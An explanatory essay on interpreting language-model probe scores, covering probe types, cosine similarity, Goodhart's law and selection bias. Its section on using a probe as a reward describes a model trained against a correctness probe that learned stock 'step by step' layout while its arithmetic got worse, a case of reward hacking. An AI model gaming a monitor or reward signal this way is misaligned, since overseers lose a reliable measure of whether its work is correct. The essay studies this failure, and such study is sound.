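# When a probe's similarity score is taken as evidence of what a model knows

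## What a probe score is and what is inferred from it

A probe is a separate procedure that predicts some property from a language model's internal numbers, such as whether a sentence is true or what the next paragraph will be about. The probe score measures how well it does this. The score may be an accuracy (the share of correct labels), an R² (the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe's predictions account for), an AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) or an average cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction). Researchers cite these scores as evidence that a model represents, plans or knows something. This inference depends on several premises, most of which can be false even when the score is high.

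### Activations, the residual stream and embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information to one another through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its result back in, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, which is why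 researchers speak of "directions" inside a model.

An embedding is also a vector, a list of numbers that a model has learned to use to represent a word, a text or some other item. Elhage and colleagues note that people often call the residual stream an "embedding", which invites confusion. It is safer to use "activation" for the numbers inside the model under study and "embedding" for vectors that represent items, especially those that a second model assigns to whole texts so that a computer can compare their meanings. Some probe scores come only from comparing these text embeddings, so any quirks of the second model affect the scores.

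### Three kinds of probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the practice back to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

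The standard probe is still a trained classifier. The experimenter runs the model on labelled texts, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, without changing the model. In a typical example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the activation's entries, converted into a probability) on the activation at the last token of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing. Belinkov points out that the resulting score depends on the classifier and the labelled data as well as on the model.

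Other researchers skip the training and subtract one average from another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the average activation over true statements, μ⁺, and the average over false ones, μ⁻, and used the difference as a direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To score a new statement, Marks and Tegmark took the dot product of its activation with θ, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) needs only fifty labelled examples to build a direction of this type. Marks and Tegmark preferred this method to logistic regression because logistic regression can miss the direction of truth if the model stores an unrelated feature along a direction that partly overlaps with it. Logistic regression tilts its boundary to avoid interference from that feature, which also tilts the direction it returns away from truth. In their tests,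 the difference of averages classified statements about as accurately as the alternatives, and changing activations along its direction had more effect on the model's answers.

A direction yields a number for every activation, including those to which the property does not apply. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) built a difference-of-averages probe that separated true from false statements about city locations well in Llama-3-8B. The probe also labelled statements that were neither true nor false as one or the other with high confidence, even with an added statistical step meant to set such cases aside.

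The remaining kind of probe is a decoder, which produces text. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, at the break between two paragraphs and tried to decode the next paragraph from it. They built two decoders. Continuation ParaScope copies the residual stream into a second run of the same model, with an otherwise blank context, and generates up to 128 tokens. TAE ParaScope trains a linear map from the residual stream to the embedding space of SONAR, an autoencoder that compresses text into a vector (here of 1,024 numbers) and can expand the vector into text again. Because a decoded paragraph can be partly right, they used an embedding model to embed both it and the paragraph Llama actually wrote, then took the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. They also had another language model grade the match against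 a rubric.

### Cosine similarity and its average

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product, a · b, divided by the product of their lengths, where the length ‖a‖ is the square root of a · a. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

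Suppose activations had only two entries, and that true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The truth direction would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0). For a new statement with activation (3, 4), the dot product with that direction is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6. The lengths of the two vectors are 5 and 2, so the cosine is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6. The cosine does not depend on the length of either vector. For example, changing the direction to (4, 0) would double both its length and the dot product, so the cosine would still be 0.6.

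An average similarity is the mean cosine over all examples. If three decoded paragraphs have cosines of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30 with their references, the average is 1.65 / 3 = 0.55. Pochinkov and colleagues obtained the same average for TAE ParaScope, and 0.43 for Continuation ParaScope.

Neither figure means much without a comparison. Belinkov illustrates this with an invented probing result of 87.8, which nobody can call high or low on its own. *ParaScopes* provides a comparison by running the same measurement on texts produced in other ways. When the model wrote from a blank context, with no access to the earlier text or the stored activations, it averaged 0.20. This blind baseline shows that the working scale does not start at zero. Given a blank context plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph, the model averaged 0.50. Given the whole earlier text and asked to write the paragraph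 afresh, it averaged 0.82. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude from these results that the activations hold information equivalent to about five tokens of the future text.

The cosine can also be used to compare two directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed the same concept's direction from separate halves of the data and measured how well they agreed. For one model reading English text, the agreement at the last token averaged 0.86 when the direction was a difference of averages and 0.52 when it was the weights of a trained classifier. In Yoruba the figures were 0.11 and −0.02, so the two halves gave nearly unrelated directions. The ranking of the two methods is provisional because the study did not repeat the comparison at layers chosen to suit the classifiers, but the Yoruba result is a reason to avoid calling any one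 estimate "the" direction for a concept.

### Four claims that one score is used to support

The most modest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some stated probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning this way, so that a model plans a paragraph if information about the paragraph is decodable before the model writes it. A score well above the blind baseline is good evidence of decodability, though the word "planning" suggests much more than that. *Probes and Validity*, a short reference note on the method, says that a probe that recovers parts of speech with 95% accuracy shows only that parts of speech are readable.

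A stronger claim is that the activations carry the property beyond what the input makes obvious. The activations cannot contain information that the input lacks, because the model computes them from the input, but they can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout holds more information, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, their probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at a late layer, although no layer can hold more information about the image than the one before it. The layers had made the information easier for a simple classifier to use. The stronger claim is therefore about what the model has done with its input, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests it by measuring how well simple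 features of the input predict the property without the activations.

A further claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that the property affects the output. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation, can test this directly. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in activations computed for the true statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Computing a probe score involves no intervention, because the classifier sits outside the model and the model would produce the same output without it.

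Finally, people say that the model knows X. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that researchers describe truth probes as accessing a model's "knowledge" or "beliefs". *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, from Oliver's Notes, uses "the model knows X" to mean only that a stated procedure can decode X from the activations while the model's output does not express X in the corresponding way. This convention is usable, but philosophers generally require more for knowledge.

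Evidence for one of these claims has to be checked again before it counts as evidence for another, because one can be true without the other. A model can use a property that is obvious from the input, such as the presence of the word "not", and it can compute something difficult that never affects what it writes.

### The premises of the inference

Anyone who argues from an average similarity to a statement about what a model knows relies on seven premises.

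1. The similarity measure tracks the likeness intended. It may not: Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derive cases in which the cosine of learned embeddings is arbitrary, and Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that it understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements.
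2. The average reflects typical cases. A mean can also come from a mixture of hits and misses, and Pochinkov and colleagues describe Continuation ParaScope as quite accurate on some paragraphs and completely off the task on others.
3. The input alone does not explain the score. Garg found that a classifier with access only to the wording of conversations identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, about as well as published probes that read activations (0.94 to 0.98).
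4. The probe and the prompt do not explain the score. A flexible classifier can learn the task from its own training examples, which is what control tasks (the same procedure run on meaningless labels) are meant to expose, and a decoder that is itself a language model can supply plausible text of its own.
5. The model uses what the probe found. The probe is no part of the model's own computation, so it may pick up a by-product that has no effect on the output.
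6. Use of this kind amounts to knowledge. An activation can sway a model's answers while standing for something cheaper than the fact, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China" that Marks and Tegmark discuss.
7. Nobody selected the score or trained for it. If researchers report the best of many layers, or train a model to raise the number, the number can go up without the property, which is the problem that Goodhart's law describes.

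A classifier scored by accuracy involves no similarity measure, so the premise about likeness is replaced by the premise that examples labeled "true" and "false" differ in truth and not in something correlated with it, such as how probable the wording is. Marks and Tegmark found that among plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation changed to −0.63. A probe trained only on the plain statements could therefore reach high accuracy by detecting the text's probability instead of its truth.

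The weaker claims need fewer of the premises. If the input text explains the whole score, the property may still be decodable from the activations, but the score no longer supports the claim that the model has worked something out. A failed premise removes the support that the score seemed to give, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the property. Errors can also lower a score, as when a probe is too simple for the way the model stores the information. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that if their method failed to decode a plan, the model might still have one that their decoders could not read.

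## Goodhart's law and the pressure put on a score

A probe score that is good evidence when a researcher first computes it can become poor evidence once people use it to choose layers, prompts or whole models. The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy.

### The law in its two wordings

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) gives the example of wedding rings. The number sold in April predicts the number of weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might therefore restrict ring sales. Couples would then marry without rings, and ring sales would no longer predict weddings or births.

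The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart had in mind a relationship between two quantities that breaks when someone acts on one of them. Strathern's version mentions only the measure, which makes it easier to remember and also easier to apply to any measure that turns out to be bad. For a probe, the relationship is between its score and the target property, such as whether the model represents its next paragraph.

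### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In their basic set-up, every possible state of the world has a value on the goal, G, which nobody can observe, and a value on a metric, M, which people can. Someone then keeps only the states whose M is above a threshold. With probes, G is the target property, M is the probe score, and the states might be layers, prompts, statements or models. The paper describes four ways the relationship can fail.

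Regressional Goodhart happens because a metric is partly error, so anyone who picks high values also picks large errors. A researcher who fits a probe at every layer and reports the highest score has probably found a layer that is better than average, but chance has probably raised the score too.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. The cause may be a rule that fitted the available data but was too simple to work beyond it, or a change in the thing measured or in the instrument, as when the wind is too strong for a wind gauge and the gauge reads low. Suppose a researcher fits a truth direction on plain statements about cities, then searches millions of texts for the highest scorers. Every text gets a score, so the top of the list could consist of questions and gibberish, which are neither true nor false. *Embedded Agency* (2019),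 an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to change things, whereas the previous two mechanisms only require someone to choose among them. Suppose a probe for correct answers actually detects a tidy, step-by-step layout, because a model tends to write tidily when it can solve the problem. Picking the tidiest answers would still favour correct ones, but instructing the model to write tidily would raise every answer's score without correcting any of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example for reward models, which learn to score answers as people would. If informative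 answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the most direct case, a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. A researcher could raise a probe's score in the same way by adding the probe's direction to the activation before reading it.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with its own goals influences a metric, or its inputs, because it expects someone else to use that metric to make a choice.

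Reporting the best layer's score only selects among existing scores, but training a model to raise a probe's score changes the model itself. That can add causal Goodhart effects to the regressional and extremal ones.

### How much of a high score to believe

The regressional form has a simple formula. Suppose that

score = property + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of the property. The best straight-line prediction of the property from the score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. The noise is independent of the property, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is just var(property). The variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. Measuring both the score and the property from their averages, this gives:

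expected property = score × var(property) / (var(property) + var(noise))

If the property and the noise both follow normal distributions, this is the exact expected value. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so when a score is 2 above the mean, the property is expected to be 1 above its mean, and noise accounts for the other 1. If the noise had nine times the variance of the property, the property would be expected to be only 0.2 above its mean.

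In an invented but realistic case, a researcher tests a truth probe at every layer on 200 labelled statements, and the accuracies average 0.80. Sampling error alone has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.0008, a standard deviation of about 0.028. Suppose the layers' real accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02, or a variance of 0.0004. Real differences then account for 0.0004 / 0.0012, or one third, of the variance in the observed scores. A layer that scored 0.86 is 0.06 above the average, but its expected real accuracy is only a third as far above it, at 0.82. The researcher can't observe the variance of the real accuracies directly, but can estimate it by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores.

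*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. With normal distributions, this gives the formula above. The correction never reverses the ranking, so the layer with the highest score is still the best choice.

This depends on the noise having no extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same equation with different kinds of noise. Normally distributed noise produces only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but still more common than huge values of the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower values of the goal.

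For example, suppose the property has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of every 100 probes, 99 read it exactly and one has a bug that adds 10. A score of 3 then means the property is 3 above its mean, but a score of 10 almost certainly means the probe has the bug and the property is near its mean. Accuracy and cosine similarity have a fixed maximum, so they cannot have a power-law tail in the strict sense, but a programming error that leaks the labels into the activations can still rank a worthless probe first. The shrinkage formula cannot correct this kind of error, so someone has to look for the bug.

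### Choosing the best of 36 layers

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for a property at each of a model's 36 layers and reports the best score, but none of the layers contains any information about the property. If the scores are independent and normally distributed around chance, each has a 98.2% probability of being less than 2.1 standard deviations above chance. The probability that all 36 are below that threshold is 0.982^36, or about 0.52. The best score is therefore above the threshold nearly half the time, and it averages about 2.1 standard deviations above chance.

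For a yes-or-no property and 200 test statements, the standard deviation of accuracy from guessing is about 0.035, so the best of the 36 guessing layers would score about 0.575 on average. Anyone who treated that layer as the only one tested would calculate that chance produces a result this good about once in fifty times, and might well publish the result.

Scores from different layers are correlated, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and researchers usually test all layers on the same examples. If every pair of layer scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 36 would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above chance. But researchers can usually vary more than the layer. Trying three kinds of probe with four prompts at each of 36 layers gives 432 scores. If those scores were independent and worthless, the best would average about 3 standard deviations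 above chance.

The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. A layer that won only by luck would then score 0.50 on average. Another remedy is to repeat the whole search many times, shuffling the labels each time, and compare the best score from the real labels with the best scores from the shuffled ones. This accounts for correlation between layers, since the shuffled searches use the same layers.

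Both remedies address only luck. If the probe detects how probable the wording is rather than whether the statement is true, and the new examples have the same link between wording and truth, the probe will do just as well on them.

### The objection that the score is merely invalid

One can accept all of this and still think that Goodhart's law has little to do with it. Psychologists have an older term, construct validity, for whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic statement of the idea in 1955. Roughly, an interpretation of a test is justified when the scores relate to other observations as the theory of the trait predicts. A truth probe that really detects the probability of the text fails this requirement from the start, even if nobody optimises for its score.

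Steele makes the same distinction from the perspective of economics. He writes that Goodhart's law is about genuine statistical regularities that depend on the conditions under which people collected the data, not about spurious ones.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects more narrowly that the regressional form isn't Goodhart's law. A coach who recruits basketball players by height will miss some excellent shorter players, but height was an imperfect guide to skill before the coach used it and is no worse afterwards. Manheim answered that his paper with Garrabrant had clarified the link to a related statistical effect, in which the most extreme cases on one quantity are usually not the most extreme on another, even if the two are closely correlated.

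In the equal-variance example, the correlation between score and property is 0.71 over all cases, but only 0.32 among cases whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The score is therefore much worse at ranking cases that were selected for their high scores. But a one-point increase in score still corresponds to an average increase of half a point in the property, because selection has narrowed the range of scores without changing the relationship between the two. The forum post therefore seems right by Goodhart's own wording. Whether it is also right by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition depends on whether a lower correlation counts as a collapse.

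Few published probe scores are free of pressure. Researchers choose the layer, the prompt and the type of probe, and they are more likely to write up a high score than a low one. Fitting the classifier is also a kind of optimisation. *Probes and Validity* gives the example of a classifier with enough capacity to memorise which words have which labels, and describes its high score as a case of Goodhart's law at the level of the probe. In that example, the pressure acts on the classifier's weights and does not change the language model.

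This reply adds little for scores that researchers have only selected. The selected score is too high, researchers can use fresh data to measure by how much, and "selection bias" describes the problem at least as well as "Goodhart's law". The law is still a useful reminder to ask how many scores the researchers chose from.

Training a model to raise the score, however, changes the model, so evidence that the score was valid for the old model may not apply to the new one. Someone who relies on construct validity can repeat the validation after training, but the reason for repeating it is the one Goodhart gave. The objection therefore holds for a score that nobody has optimised, and mostly holds for one that somebody has selected. It fails when a score tracked the property before training but not afterwards. To show that this has happened, a study needs measurements from both before and after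 training.

### Cosine similarity in latent visual reasoning

A vision-language model answers questions about images. In latent visual reasoning, the model produces a series of "latents" before it answers. These are activations that it feeds back to itself as input in place of words. During training, each latent has a target, which is the embedding of the part of the image that matters for the question. Researchers in this field measure how close a latent is to its target with either cosine similarity or mean squared error (the average squared difference between the entries). They use this closeness both to train the latents and to judge how good they are.

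Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested whether closer latents go with better answers. They trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, on the same 438,000 questions and answers. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, was:

loss = error on the answer + 0.1 × mean squared error between latent and target

Cosine similarity was therefore the reported quality measure, not the training target itself. But a latent with zero squared error has a cosine of 1 with its target, and training that reduces the squared error will usually raise the cosine too.

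The baseline variant used this loss throughout. The noise variant added random noise to the image embeddings that the model received in training. The release variant dropped the second term of the loss for the last 1,000 of its 2,500 training steps. The two progressive variants produced their latents in stages, first for an enlarged box around the relevant part of the image and then for the part itself. The three-stage version added a stage without a target between these two.

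Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy mainly on V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered scenes. They measured the cosine on separate images held out from the training data.

| Variant | Cosine with target | V\*Bench accuracy (%) | Change with latents set to zero (points) | Change with another question's latents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
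| Noise | 0.556 | 71.7 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Release | 0.464 | 69.6 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Progressive, two stages | 0.777 | 57.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Progressive, three stages | 0.769 | 57.1 | +2.1 | +2.6 |

The two-stage variant raised the cosine from the baseline's 0.555 to 0.777, while accuracy fell from 70.2% to 57.1%, which is 25 fewer correct answers out of 191. Across all five variants, the correlation between cosine and accuracy was −0.94. The progressive variants scored five to six points below the baseline on BLINK, another benchmark of visual perception, but only one to two points below it on a third, MMVP.

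The correlation is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two progressive variants, which are nearly the same point, produce the whole effect. For the other three variants the correlation is about +0.7, though three points are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Zhang and colleagues give an interval of −0.987 to −0.611 for the full correlation, but they obtained it by simulating chance variation on the 191 questions for the same five variants, so it doesn't predict where a sixth variant would fall. Besides having a different cosine, the progressive variants have extra stages and generate 16 latents per stage when answering, while the others generate 8 in total. The experiment therefore shows that a large gain in cosine can come with a large loss of accuracy, but not that raising the cosine generally makes models worse.

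The release variant may be the more informative comparison, because there the training pressure changed the measure, cosine, with almost no effect on the goal, accuracy. Removing the pressure on the latents lowered the cosine from 0.555 to 0.464, but the model answered only one fewer question correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models needed their latents. As a model worked on a question, they set its latents to zero, added random noise at three strengths, or swapped in the latents from another question. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight questions. The models seem to have answered mostly without using their latents, because swapping in those from another question should have sharply lowered accuracy if the answers depended on what the latents contained.

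Zhang and colleagues put too much trust in the smaller differences in the table. They treat it as meaningful that swapping latents helped the baseline and hurt the noise variant, even though the two have nearly identical cosines. But with the swap, the baseline answered only three more questions correctly, and the noise variant one fewer.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted logistic-regression probes to predict the letter of the correct answer. Depending on the variant, the probes were right 49% to 69% of the time from the activation just before the model answers, and 33% to 42% of the time from the last latent. Always guessing A would score 37%, since A is the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so a linear probe could recover very little about the answer from the latents.

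The variants differ by up to 15 points, which is odd if the latents hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second term of the loss changes weights shared by the whole language model, and so affects the answers without going through the latents. This explanation fits their results, but they inferred it by elimination and did not test it directly.

On that explanation, *Cosine Misleads* describes a case close to the causal form of Goodhart's law, since training raised the measure in a way that bypassed the goal. But Zhang and colleagues do not show that the cosine tracked accuracy before people began to train on it. A critic could therefore fairly argue that the problem is construct validity, and that the cosine was never a valid measure of how useful the latents were.

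### When the probe is the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) does have a "before". It is a student project for a Stanford course, and its main experiment uses a very small model of half a billion parameters, so it is weaker evidence than a replicated study of larger models, but its design fits the question unusually well.

The model had to solve number puzzles by writing an equation that uses each of three or four given numbers once and equals a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. At this stage, the reward came from a short program that checked each answer. They then fitted a linear probe to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe's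 AUROC was 0.98, so it almost always ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one.

The probe worked well for choosing among finished answers. The model's accuracy on a first attempt was 54.9%. When it made 16 attempts at each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose to 67.0%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's estimated probability of correctness as the reward, and kept the checking program only for monitoring. Over 100 training steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. A check at step 20 would not have revealed a problem, because the probe score had risen to 0.56 and accuracy was still 0.58. By step 40 the probe score was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.53, and by step 60 they were 0.95 and 0.39.

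A second run started from an earlier version of the model, before any reinforcement learning. The probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17, and the two began to diverge within the first 20 steps.

To find out what the model had learned to do, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock wording and layout in its reasoning, such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. In the model they had fitted the probe on, 15% of attempts contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every attempt contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

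This is nearly a textbook case of causal Goodhart. Orderly writing and correct arithmetic went together in the probe's training examples, so the probe gave orderly writing higher scores. Training the model then produced orderly writing without correct arithmetic. Choosing among 16 attempts had been safe because it didn't change the model's behavior, and the two still went together in those attempts.

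Yeung and Ramaswamy also multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. A wrong answer therefore received almost no reward, however high its probe score, and accuracy did not collapse. The first answer in each attempt was correct 61.1% of the time, against 58.3% for a model trained on the checking program's score alone, a difference they do not treat as reliable. This method needs a checking program, but people are most likely to want a probe as a reward for tasks that have none, such as open-ended writing.

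Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward experiments on their larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, and one arithmetic puzzle is a narrow test, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other settings. The before-and-after comparison still answers the validity objection in this case, because the probe was an excellent measure of correctness for the model they fitted it on, and optimising for its score made it a bad one. An AUROC from before training is therefore no guide to what the probe's score means afterwards. A researcher who has trained a model against a probe needs new labelled examples from the trained model, both to test the old probe and to fit a new one, and a measure of the property that was not used in training.

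## What cosine similarity does and does not measure

A cosine similarity can mislead even if nobody selected it or trained a model to raise it. It measures the angle between two vectors, and a small angle is evidence that two items are alike only if the model places similar items in similar directions. Training often does not favor this arrangement, because very different arrangements of the vectors would produce exactly the same outputs.

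### Changes that cosine ignores and changes that alter it

Cosine similarity stays the same when either vector's length changes or when both vectors rotate together. It can change when the same vector is added to both (a shared offset) or when some dimensions are stretched more than others.

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99, and each has a length of √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If vectors in this space average (10, 0), subtracting that average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The two items differ from the average in opposite ways, which the shared 10 had hidden. The average has to come from a broad sample, because subtracting the average of only two different vectors always leaves them pointing in opposite directions.

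Stretching coordinates unequally can change the cosine between two vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of each gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a dot product of 8 and a squared length of 10 each, so their cosine is 0.8. Dividing the first coordinate by three instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

Many models use a vector only by taking its dot product with another vector, as when a recommender system scores a film by the dot product of the film's vector and a user's. If the user's vector is (6, 2), its dot products with the original pair, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are 8 and 4. Tripling the films' first coordinates and dividing the user's by three changes the films' vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user's to (2, 2), but the dot products are still 8 and 4. The same adjustment works for every user, so the system makes the same recommendations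 even though the cosine between the two films rises from 0 to 0.8.

### One fitted model with many sets of cosines

Steck and colleagues showed that standard recommender models have this freedom. Their data are a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of B are the item embeddings, the rows of XA are the user embeddings, and each prediction is the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding. They compared two common training objectives:

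Objective 1: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Objective 2: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The double bars with a square stand for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In both objectives, the first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large values, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Objective 1, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Let D be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, which means that it multiplies each dimension by its own number. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged:

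(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

The error, the penalty and every prediction are therefore the same for any D, so the training objective does not determine D. But the cosines between items depend on D.

Two users and two films are enough to see this. Suppose one user watched the first film twice and the second once, the other user did the reverse, and λ is 1. The best ABᵀ then has 0.7 in its diagonal entries and 0.2 in the other two. All of these item embeddings produce it, each with a suitable A:

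| Embedding of film 1 | Embedding of film 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| (0.67, 0.50) | (0.67, −0.50) | 0.29 |
| (0.64, 0.35) | (0.64, −0.35) | 0.53 |

Other choices of D would give any value between −1 and 1. Steck and colleagues prove that when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, some D makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. Their proof uses the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, which splits the data into independent patterns with strengths σ. The best product is V diag(1/(1 + λ/σ²)) Vᵀ. If the whole diagonal matrix is included in A, then B is V, whose rows are at right angles to one another. By cosine similarity, no item would then resemble any other, although the model would predict just as well as before.

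Objective 2 penalises the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty. It therefore gives only one set of cosines for each value of λ. In the two-film example, the cosine is close to 0.5 when λ is close to zero, 0.67 when λ is 0.5, and 1 when λ is 1. People usually choose λ to improve predictions, without considering its effect on the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines from Objective 2 are the best available measure of similarity in meaning.

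Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted embeddings with 50 dimensions. Which items looked alike varied greatly across three reasonable choices of D. They compared the results by eye, and the models were linear. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because training applies different penalties to different layers, but they did not test this.

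### Label vectors in language models

A language model's last step has the same form. The model has a label vector, or "unembedding", for every token in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the final activation with each label vector to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final activation for the text x, g(y) is the label vector of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. In the ICML workshop paper *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove that for any two labels there are two other models that also give the same probabilities for every input, one in which the cosine of the labels' vectors is 1 and one in which it is −1.

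Adding the same vector v to every label vector changes each score by f(x) · v, which is the same for all tokens and cancels out of the fraction. Suppose two tokens have the label vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Adding (1, −2) to both gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 1. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) instead gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1. If the final activation f(x) is (3, 1), the original scores are 3 and 1. The first addition changes them to 4 and 2, and the second changes them to 1 and −1. The probabilities are the same in all three cases because they depend only on the gap between the scores, which is always 2.

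Subtracting the average of all the label vectors removes this ambiguity, but it does not make the cosine a guide to the probabilities, as Nielsen (2026) points out in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*. Giving every label vector the same length does not do so either. For example, the label vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) average zero and all have length 1. A final activation of (5, 5) gives the first two tokens a score of 5 and the others −5, so the first two each have a probability of almost one half, even though the cosine between their label vectors is 0.

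Cosines between label vectors are informative for a sigmoid classifier, which decides on each label separately and can assign several at once. In the simplest version, a label applies when the dot product of its vector with the activation is positive. The vectors' lengths don't affect the sign, so only the angles matter. Two labels whose vectors have a cosine of −1 can never apply together. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the full set of pairwise cosines determines which combinations of labels are possible.

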